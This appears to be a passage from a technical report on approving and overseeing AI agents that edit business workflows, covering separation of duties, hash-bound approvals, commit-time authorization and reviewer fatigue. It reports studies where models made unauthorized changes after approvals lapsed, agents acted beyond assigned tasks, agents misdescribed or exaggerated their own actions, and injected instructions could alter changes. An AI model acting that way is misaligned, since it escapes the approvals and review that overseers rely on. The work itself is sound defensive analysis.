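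Code has the same problem, since testing a pull request means running code that possibly nobody has read. GitHub Actions, which runs these tests, can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a person has to approve the tests before they run. Waiting for approval slows the work down, and since March 2026 a repository's administrators have been able to remove the requirement. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Where approval is still required, reviewers need to read the change before the tests run as well as before the merge, paying particular attention to the files that define the automated jobs.

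### Workflows that can do more than their authors

The company gave the offboarding agent no rights over staff accounts. The workflow it edits has a login that can disable all of them. If the agent can also publish, it can bring about anything in

E ∪ W,

where E is the agent's effective rights and W is the rights of the stored logins that its workflows can use. The intersection rule keeps account rights out of E but does nothing about W.

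A mistake is enough to cause harm. Suppose the agent finds that the workflow missed some leavers, and changes the condition that selects them from "end date is today" to "end date is not in the future". If the personnel system stores an empty end date as zero, every current employee now meets the condition. The platform allows the edit because the agent has permission to edit workflows. On the next run, the staff directory lets the workflow disable those employees' accounts because the workflow's login has permission to do so. Both checks worked as intended, but neither compared the agent's rights with the workflow's.

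If the agent has no publishing right, it can only propose such a change, and the outcome depends on whether a reviewer notices the faulty condition. A platform could also check, before publication, that the person publishing a workflow holds every right its steps will use. This would stop a junior colleague from publishing a workflow that disables accounts, but the administrator would pass the check and could still publish the faulty condition.

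Limiting what the workflow's own login can do protects the company even when the reviewer misses the fault. The directory could accept requests from this login only for people the personnel department has marked as departed, and for no more than ten accounts a day. Slack's limits on steps also help, because an administrator can reserve the step that reaches a sensitive system for a few people. Workflows that already contain the step keep it, so an agent with permission to edit such a workflow might still be able to misuse the step.

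### Connections that lend out their owner's rights

An administrator might build a workspace agent that answers questions about offboarding, connect it to the staff directory with her own login and publish it to the company. If the agent has a tool for disabling accounts, a colleague in marketing may be able to disable them through the administrator's connection. OpenAI warns companies about this risk and recommends using a service account that can access only what the agent needs.

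A workspace agent in Slack must use shared connections, which rely on stored logins, for all its apps because Slack can't pause a run while each person logs in. Everyone in the channel who can trigger the agent then works through the same connections. An agent that was safe in ChatGPT, where each employee used their own account, can become a confused deputy when its owner adds it to a channel. OpenAI advises owners who use a personal account for a connection in Slack to keep the agent in a trusted channel of company employees and to limit the actions the connection allows.

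Approval prompts may help less here than they seem to. The prompt appears during the run, so the colleague who started the run will probably answer it. He can confirm that the agent understood him, but he is approving the use of somebody else's rights. A useful approval would have to come from the administrator or someone responsible for the staff directory.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a change may not also accept it. Accountants used it long before computers. A clerk who can both enter a supplier's invoice and approve its payment can invent a supplier and collect the money. If different clerks do the two tasks, the fraud needs an accomplice, and the second clerk may also catch an honest mistake.

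IT departments adopted the rule because a programmer who can single-handedly alter the payroll system can get round every control in the accounts office. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reinforced the practice by requiring listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Their auditors therefore also ask who can change the systems that produce the figures.

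Separating the right to build agents from the right to publish them doesn't guarantee that different people hold those rights. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, a member can hold several roles, some of them through groups. A company might give each right to a different group and then put the same person in both. Staff can also alternate between writing and reviewing changes. Two administrators can approve each other's changes, as long as the platform records who made each one and refuses an approval from that person.

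The rule is hard to follow in a small team or during an emergency. If a faulty workflow is locking people out overnight, waiting for a second administrator prolongs the damage. Tines records any reason a user gives for bypassing approval, so a colleague can at least review the decision later. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than publishing a hurried repair, because people have already reviewed the earlier version or seen it in use.

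### Who is the author?

Separation of duties assumes that a change has an identifiable author. When an administrator asks for a repair and the agent writes it, the platform has to decide whose approval should not count. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of Copilot's edits and the person who requested them as co-author, and does not count that person's approval. Since June 2026, GitHub's automatic release notes have also credited the developer "with" Copilot, according to *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

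If only the agent counted as the author, the administrator could request any change and then approve it as an independent reviewer. Before coding agents were common, GitHub (2022) addressed a similar problem by adding a setting to stop people from using an automated job to supply a required approval and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. It still allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing setups.

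The administrator's approval does not have to count as the second one just because she wrote only a single sentence and may know no more about the edit than any other reviewer, or because she knows best what the repair was for. She can still read the change, test it and reject it.

The agent has to count as an author too, or another run of the same agent could approve its work. In late August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The option is off by default and still in preview, and GitHub doesn't say in the announcement whether it covers pull requests that Copilot wrote. If it does, and a repository requires one approval, the person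 who requested the change could be the only human involved.

According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer also uses the instructions in the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore alter the standards Copilot applies to it. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and it would be wise for them to exclude its instruction files.

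A reviewer can ask Copilot to rewrite part of a pull request, and GitHub then records the reviewer as a co-author of that edit. But GitHub's published rule blocks approval only from the person who originally requested the pull request, so a reviewer who requested half of the final code might still be able to approve all of it. A stricter rule would block approval from anyone who requested any part of the change.

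Some changes have no requester because a schedule or an event started the agent. GitHub attributes these changes to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them. The creator may never have seen the event, and if the event's text came from outside the company, an outsider may have influenced the change more than any employee did. By default, GitHub's automations ignore events from people without write access to the repository.

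Whether another platform can apply such rules depends on how the agent logs in. If the agent impersonates the administrator, the platform records her as the author and can refuse her approval, even though it has no record that an agent was involved. If the agent uses a service account, the platform treats the two accounts as unrelated and may accept her approval of a change she requested. A delegation token names both the administrator and the agent, so the platform can refuse an approval from either.

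## What must an approval cover before an agent's action runs?

Suppose the platform lets neither the agent nor the administrator who requested the repair approve it, so a colleague has to review the change. His approval protects the company only if the version that goes live is the one he read. If the approval covers more than he read, or stays valid after someone edits the draft, the agent can deploy changes that nobody has accepted.

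### Session, tool, plan or single action

Approval prompts differ mainly in how much one "yes" allows.

| What the approver accepts | What can then run without another question |
| --- | --- |
| The session | Anything within the agent's effective rights until the session ends |
| The tool for editing workflows | Any edit to any of the 60 workflows |
| The plan "swap the two steps, test, publish" | Whatever the agent takes those steps to mean |
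| One exact action | The replacement of version 41 of the offboarding workflow with this draft |

Approving a session adds almost no limits beyond the agent's existing permissions. Approving a tool has the same gap as a fixed tool list, because it specifies the operation but not the workflow.

A plan is easy to read and close to how the approver thinks about the job, but it leaves details open, and agents revise their plans. If the agent discovers that the email addresses come from a shared lookup workflow, it may add an edit there that the approver never saw. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. A company can do this by limiting the agent to what the approved plan covers and requiring another approval before each consequential step.

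According to *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, approving a goal does not mean approving whichever reasonable way the agent chooses to reach it. For actions with serious consequences, the agent should prepare the action in full without carrying it out, and a person should then approve that exact action before it runs. On the slides' scale, the offboarding agent could read logs without asking, and it would notify the team when it saved a shared draft. Publishing the repair would need approval of the exact change, and deleting data would normally need approval from two people. Some sorting of this kind is necessary because repeated prompts lead users to click "Allow" by reflex, as Li and colleagues note.

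### What makes an approval valid

An approval must be something the agent cannot produce itself. When an agent works in a browser where the administrator is logged in, it may be able to press the "approve" button, and the record will show that she approved. Vuppala, writing in Biometric Update, thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent cannot supply, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on a person's device). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a way to prove human approval to the target system. The agent may report that a person approved a specific action only if its message carries that person's passkey signature over a hash of the action's data. The signature shows that someone responded to this request, but an ordinary passkey prompt displays the name of the site rather than the action, so the person still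 needs a reliable description of the action from another source.

The approval must also state the exact effect, since nobody can judge consequences that the request doesn't specify. In UT Austin's example, before an agent publishes a make-up quiz, the approver sees the course, the quiz, the student who will receive it, the opening and closing times and a fingerprint of the questions. A request that said only "Approve deployment" would leave out the equivalent details of a software release.

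An approval should expire, because the approver judged the situation as it was at the time. The slides use a lifetime of 15 minutes, which a company would have to lengthen for a change it wants to publish overnight. An approval should also work only once. Otherwise, an approval to disable an account could be used to disable it again after the employee had been rehired. Single use causes trouble when a connection fails after the system has saved a request but before the agent receives a response. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request.

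Trusted code has to generate the description of the change that the approver reads. The agent might describe its repair as swapping two steps when it has also changed the condition that selects leavers, by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Code that compares the draft with the live version would list both changes.

Any edit to an approved action cancels the approval. Exempting small edits would require someone to decide which edits are small, and changing a few words can turn a correct condition into one that locks out every current employee. If the approver is unavailable, the action waits. UT Austin recommends that a blocked action return the reason, the current state and a proposed new request, so that a person can decide quickly.

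### Binding the approval to the effect

Effect binding is the property that an approval is valid only for the exact action that was shown. Suppose the offboarding workflow is at version 41 and the repair is ready as a draft. A record of the proposed action could look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "action": "publish_workflow",
  "definition_sha256": "6be0…",
  "lookup_workflow_version": 12,
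  "replaces_version": 41,
  "workflow": "offboarding"
}
```

The approval then goes through six steps:

1. The platform's own code builds the record from the saved draft and the live system.
2. It puts the record in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and fixed rules for spacing and numbers, so that the same action always produces the same text.
3. It computes a hash of that text. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one.
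4. It shows the colleague the record in readable form, along with the differences between version 41 and the draft.
5. He approves, and the platform stores the hash with his identity, an expiry time and a number that it will accept only once.
6. When the agent asks to publish, the platform builds a new record from what is about to go live, hashes it and compares the two hashes.

Let a be the action the colleague saw, a′ the action about to run, C the conversion to standard form and H the hash function. The platform publishes only if the approval is unexpired and unused and

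H(C(a′)) = H(C(a)).

If the agent changes the leavers' condition after the approval, the hashes of the definition and the record both change, and the platform refuses to run the repair. It also refuses if another administrator publishes version 42 in the meantime, because the new record contains 42 where the approved one contained 41. Without the version field, the repair would silently overwrite that administrator's work.

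*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a working version of the standard form that sorts the fields, allows only whole numbers and uses SHA-256, a common hash function. A production system would also need rules for Unicode, in which one accented name can have two encodings. Without such rules, the platform might refuse an action that somebody had properly approved.

The comparison detects changes only to what the record contains. If the record left out the version of the lookup workflow, a later change to that version could alter what the repair does while the hashes still matched. Like a Terraform plan, the record also leaves out the accounts that the workflow will disable later. If the colleague overlooks a faulty condition, effect binding guarantees that the faulty version goes live.

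UT Austin also advises keeping a receipt for every effect. The receipt records who released the action, which objects changed and whether the observed result matches the predicted one. The system must get the observed result from the target, because the agent's own report is not evidence.

### The precedent in European payment rules

European law already requires a form of effect binding for online payments. When a bank has to authenticate a customer strongly, such as with a code on their phone, the payer must see the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the original amount and payee. A code for paying €45 to one merchant therefore cannot be used to pay €450 or to pay another merchant. The regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) calls this dynamic linking in its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong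 Customer Authentication*. It does not prescribe a technology, and it permits one-time passwords, digital signatures and similar methods.

The rule also covers batches, in which one authentication releases many payments. The code must then be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Someone pointed out in a question published by the European Banking Authority that this is hard to implement because a batch may contain thousands of account numbers. The wording also seems to leave a gap, because swapping two payees' amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A company that approves 30 account changes together can close this gap by hashing the full list of changes, although the approver still has to read it.

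Payments are easy to approve because two fields, the amount and the payee, contain nearly everything the payer cares about. A workflow has no such pair of fields, so the approval has to cover the whole definition, and the approver has more to understand.

### What the approver reads

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the name "consent integrity" to the property that an approval applies to the action that really runs. His subject is coding agents, which often write the text of their own approval prompts. He sets four conditions:

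1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the description from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as data leaving the machine or a deletion that nobody can undo.
3. The agent cannot alter, cover or answer the prompt.
4. No other action runs under the approval.

No program can fully meet the second condition, because some commands cannot be analysed before they run. Weng therefore accepts a weaker version: if the program cannot classify a command, it labels the command "uninspectable" and never presents it as safe. His prototype analyses commands, writes the descriptions and binds each approval to a hash. It relies on every action passing through the program and on the agent being unable to interfere with the prompt. Weng tested it without human approvers.

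The prototype would have prompted the user for 90.0% of 1,330 documented misuses of ordinary Unix commands, but also for 95.9% of 28,798 everyday commands. It named a specific danger for 405 of the misuses and marked the other 792 it flagged only as uninspectable, a label it also gave to 87.0% of the everyday commands. The two collections contain different tools, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a user could conclude very little from the label.

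Most of the everyday commands received the label because their tool was missing from a list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce the prompts, but every misuse that passed without a prompt used a tool on the list. Weng thinks a program cannot avoid this trade-off if it only inspects commands just before they run. The task is easier on business platforms because a request to publish a workflow has a known meaning, whereas a shell command can do almost anything. This is another reason to give agents narrow tools.

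Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar control for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself, ignoring the button's label and the model's description. The browser shows these facts on a card outside the web page, where the page cannot change them, and "Deny" is the most prominent choice. The card warns of high risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or if the task involved only reading. When the request leaves the browser, the code compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the request if they differ.

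In 293 trials with five models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and never with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no approval step. However, the approver was a simple program that denied everything the card marked as high risk. The card's facts and warnings were enough to stop every attack in the test, but the test did not measure whether a busy person would heed them. The 72% figure also depends on the assumption that people approve any action with a harmless-looking label.

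### When authority lapses before the effect

An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing the change and then carry it out. In that time, the approver may withdraw consent, another administrator may publish a new version, or someone may cancel the run. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when work passes through several agents, news of a withdrawal may not reach all of them, so some continue as if they still had consent.

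Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which checks the agent's authority again at the moment the change becomes permanent. Vendors of three released agent products have fixed 17 flaws that let a product do something its approval did not cover, or no longer covered. He would check five things:

| What he calls it | Question at the moment of the change | In the offboarding repair |
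| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Is there a live approval for this exact effect? | The colleague has not withdrawn |
| Premises | Do the facts behind the approval still hold? | Version 41 is still live |
| Dependencies | Has all required earlier work finished? | The test run is complete |
| Binding | Is this request the approved one? | The two hashes match |
| Eligibility | May this run still act? | Nobody has cancelled it |

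All five answers must belong to the same approval. Suppose the colleague approves the repair for version 41, and another administrator then publishes version 42. A second reviewer approves the repair for version 42 but then withdraws that approval. A program that checks each item separately finds an approval still in force (the colleague's) and an approval that matches the current version (the second reviewer's). It publishes the repair, although no approval still in force covers replacing version 42.

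To test whether agents notice on their own when they lose authority, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or a condition changed. In some runs the agent received no signal, and in others it received a notice or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs completed the task through an unauthorized change when no control blocked it. For Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests, the table counts only the runs the provider answered.

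| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The first column overstates how careless the models were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have found the change by rereading the data, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The three stronger models nearly always respected a notice. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool, checking after the change in 34 of 36 runs. A notice can also arrive too late, so the system that carries out the agent's action still has to check for changes first.

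Confirming that an approval still stands when the change runs is simple if one system holds both the approval and the workflow. If a separate service holds the approvals, the approver could withdraw one just after the platform checks it. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a permit for one exact effect. The approval service issues it after a final check, and the platform uses it up in the same step as the change. The approver can't recall a reservation once it is issued, so it should last only seconds. Compared with a simpler program that made the same checks, his system added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

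Strict conditions also cause refusals that protect nobody. In one test, each approval applied to one version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. A company can avoid this by listing only the fields the decision depended on, but if it leaves out a field that matters, changes to that field will go unnoticed.

### Where the gate can sit

A company can put the approval gate in the software that runs the agent, in a gateway that forwards the agent's calls to other systems, or in the system the agent changes.

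| Place | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent framework | Tool calls, before they leave the agent's program | Calls the program makes in other ways, and changes after the check |
| Gateway | Calls from every agent that connects through it | Calls by another route, and changes between the check and the effect |
| Target system | Every change to that system, whoever requests it | What the user asked for, and effects on other systems |

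The agent framework is the easiest place to start because it has access to the conversation and can ask the user a question. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points in an agent's run at which a policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. The host program must enforce the result. UT Austin points out that permission prompts in the framework apply only to the agent's tool calls. If a scheduled program calls a grading system directly, no prompt appears, and at night there may be nobody to answer one.

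A framework may also run an action using an approval that is no longer valid. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain's approval step accepted a decision and then ran the call without checking whether the approval still held. All 28 writes that had lost authorization by then went through. His added checks blocked the same 28 writes. The model had no turn between the loss of authorization and the write, so a more careful model could not have prevented it.

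A gateway can apply one set of rules to many agents, as long as the agents have no other route to the production systems. One test in *CONTINUITY* included a direct path around the gate, and the forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal path worked. The direct path violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. The company has to list every interface that can produce the same effect and either route it through the gate or close it.

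Even a gateway that every call passes through can let a change run if the approver withdraws approval just after the gateway checks it. When Santos-Grueiro kept approvals and tickets in separate services, rechecking shortly before the write stopped changes whose approval had already lapsed, but not those whose approval lapsed between the recheck and the write. Only the target system can check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro found that a target system that performs all the checks itself is as safe as one with a separate monitor in front of it.

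Many older systems have no place for such a check, and a company can't add one to software it only rents. The company can instead put the gate in an intermediary, like the provisioning service in Vuppala's design. There is still a brief interval between the check and the change, but the agent can't bypass the gate because only the intermediary has the login needed to make changes.

### Effects split over several actions

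Each approval covers one action, but several actions together can cause harm. If an agent makes 30 requests, each to disable a different account, and six colleagues approve five each, every approval is valid, but nobody may notice that a whole department has lost access. The staff directory or the gateway has to keep a running total and require approval for the combined change once the total passes a limit. Alternatively, the agent can submit the 30 accounts as one batch, so that a single approver sees the total.

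Actions that are harmful only in combination are harder to spot. Suppose one edit makes the shared lookup workflow return all employees instead of only leavers, which is harmless while only a monthly report uses it. A week later, another edit makes the offboarding workflow disable the account of everyone the lookup returns. Each reviewer sees a small, sensible change. Including the lookup's version in the record doesn't help, because the lookup has already changed by the time the second reviewer approves.

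Software can carry information from one step to the next. Weng's prototype records where each file came from, so if an agent downloads a program and later runs it, the approval prompt shows that the code came from the network. But of the misuses that passed silently, 19 wrote a file that would become dangerous only when a later command used it. Weng expects the check on the later command to catch these, and acknowledges that the tracking relies on rules of thumb. A workflow platform could do the equivalent by showing the second reviewer what the lookup returns now and when it last changed.

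Strict binding can also break up changes that belong together. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two approved writes to the same ticket at once. The first write created a new version, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain made the second write anyway. The protected system refused it, which left the job half done. If two edits depend on each other, the agent should put them in one draft, so that the approver sees the combined result and the platform publishes it in one step. Disabling accounts has no draft state, so the batch has to serve as the draft.

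## Do human reviewers catch bad changes?

Effect binding guarantees only that the approved version goes live, along with any fault the colleague overlooked.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who work with agents in August and September 2026. 63% said they require an approval or a warning before risky actions, and 50% said they require extra human review of high-risk changes. The developers were describing their own work, so the survey doesn't show how many firms have such rules. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do, though a company would need those records to find out what its reviewers had missed.

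Reviewers miss bad changes because they get too many requests, trust the agent too much, or know too little to judge the change. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Too many requests

Suppose the company's agents send the colleague 200 requests a day, and he has two hours to review them. That leaves 36 seconds for each, which is enough to recognise a routine password reset but not to work out what a new condition would do to 4,000 accounts.

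Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would accept too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to read some requests, though a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach.

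Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

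Measuring how many bad requests get through requires planting some, because the approval rate alone doesn't distinguish bad requests from good ones. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

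The fall from 17% to 5% is the best evidence here for approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the swap, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had no stake in the code, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

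*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which giving people fewer requests to review did not help them catch more bad actions. Participants, all of whom worked outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed all 18 actions. Another reviewed only the ten that a model had passed on, which included all seven out-of-task actions. The first group approved 40% of the out-of-task actions and the second approved 46%, even though the second group spent longer on each request (about 12 seconds, compared with about 8).

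Some approvals in Yan's experiment weren't mistakes, since participants were entitled to let the agent do more than they had asked, and most were happy for it to call the airport. Eighteen requests is also too few to cause the fatigue that 200 might. But the result suggests that a shorter queue isn't enough if people tend to approve whatever is in it.

### Too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. Researchers worried about it long before language models. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails.

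The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

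Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so a company can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed.

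A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak at best. If this pattern holds more widely, reviewers will scrutinize errors least when they come from an agent that is nearly always right.

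Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review more carefully either. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

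Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not clearly more careful when approving the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

### Too little knowledge

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results, and less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident.

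The researchers also traced how far each participant got. The table sorts the 43 unresolved defects by the point at which the review failed.

| What happened | Unresolved defects |
| --- | --- |
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in general terms, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
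| The participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Too much trust could explain the 29 cases in the top two rows, but so could a lack of knowledge, because people who don't know what might go wrong can't test for it. A lack of knowledge seems the likelier explanation for the other 14, since those participants did investigate a particular risk.

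A reviewer in a company often knows less than these participants, who had the complete requirements. For example, the reviewer may not know that the personnel system stores an empty end date as zero, and studying the workflow might not reveal this. The workflow needs to be tested on realistic data or reviewed by someone from the personnel department.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the reviewer enough information to judge the change. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

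### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

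| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its previous level, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Humans therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while silently approving about twice as many. The steady number of comments suggests that reviewers had already reached a fixed capacity for detailed review, although a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing.

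The usual signs of bad changes shifted little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would have broken the product immediately, reverts should have jumped when review declined. It is much weaker evidence that the remaining review works, or that the lost review was worthless. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A workflow that fails to cancel one licence for each departing employee might run for a year before anyone looks at the bill, and the administrator would then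 fix it with a new edit. Less human review could even lower the revert rate, because fewer people would know the code well enough to notice its faults.

The number of bad changes can also grow while their rate stays constant. If 2% of changes are bad enough to revert, a company that goes from 1,000 to 3,100 changes a month will have 62 such changes a month instead of 20. At this company, reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, but more slowly than pull requests as a whole.

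The figures also don't show why the rate stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people no longer caught, the AI may have written fewer obvious bugs, or human comments may always have been mostly about style and design. A company could find out by sending a random sample of changes to full human review, then comparing the faults that later emerge in those changes with the faults in the rest. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

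### Sending people only the riskiest requests

If the colleague sees only the 30 riskiest of the 200 requests, he has four minutes for each, and 170 go unseen. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the sorting works. Let s be the share of bad changes that land among the 30, d₃₀ the share of those he catches with four minutes each, and d₂₀₀ the share he catches with 36 seconds. Sorting catches more when

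s × d₃₀ > d₂₀₀.

Suppose d₃₀ is 39%, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, and d₂₀₀ is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's. Sorting then matches or beats skimming all 200 requests only if the 30 the reviewer sees contain at least 35% of the bad changes. Thirty requests picked at random would contain only 15%, so the reviewer would do better to skim all 200. The two rates come from very different tasks, but any company can make the same calculation with its own rates.

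*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human approval of every action as "already showing strain". It cites Microsoft's argument to NIST that people should review only actions with higher impact or more uncertainty. Impact is the safer criterion, because people and the model that wrote a faulty edit may both fail to flag it as uncertain.

Impact depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how many people or records it reaches. For the IT department in the example, the sorting could look like this:

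| | Reaches one person or record | Reaches many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to undo | Correct a ticket: run it, log it, check a sample | Disable 30 accounts: one approval for the whole batch |
| Hard to undo | Delete a leaver's mailbox: approval of the exact action | Delete the customer database: approval by two people |

Fixed rules should assign these tiers, because an agent may misjudge its own actions, as Kanchi's agents did when they exaggerated the severity of their incidents. The rules also have to account for an action's effects, since restoring the old offboarding workflow doesn't bring back a mailbox the new one has deleted. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that systems not treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the user may only be approving out of fatigue.

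Letting each user set the tiers may not reduce the load much. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Overall, their block rate for out-of-task actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the group later than the others, so this comparison is not fully randomised.

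### Batches, samples and results

A reviewer who gets 30 account changes in one batch can see their combined effect but may miss one bad change among the 29 good ones, so the list should show unusual changes first.

Reviewers can instead check the work at a higher level, such as the agent's plan. Users seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one of its steps.

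Checking results avoids this problem. After each night's run, a program could compare the disabled accounts with the personnel department's list of leavers and alert the colleague to any difference, so he would not need to understand the workflow. This only works for harm that someone can repair afterwards, and the list has to come from a source the agent can't change.

Some of the 170 unseen requests also need checking, or nobody will learn whether the sorting works. Suppose the colleague reviews the 25 riskiest requests each day and five chosen at random from the rest. Over 20 working days, he sees 100 random ones. If 2% of the rest are bad, the chance that at least one reaches him is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, though he still has to recognise it. People may resist working this way at first. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants who had to oversee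 an AI that graded exams first tried to regrade every paper. On reflection, they thought checking a chosen subset was more achievable.

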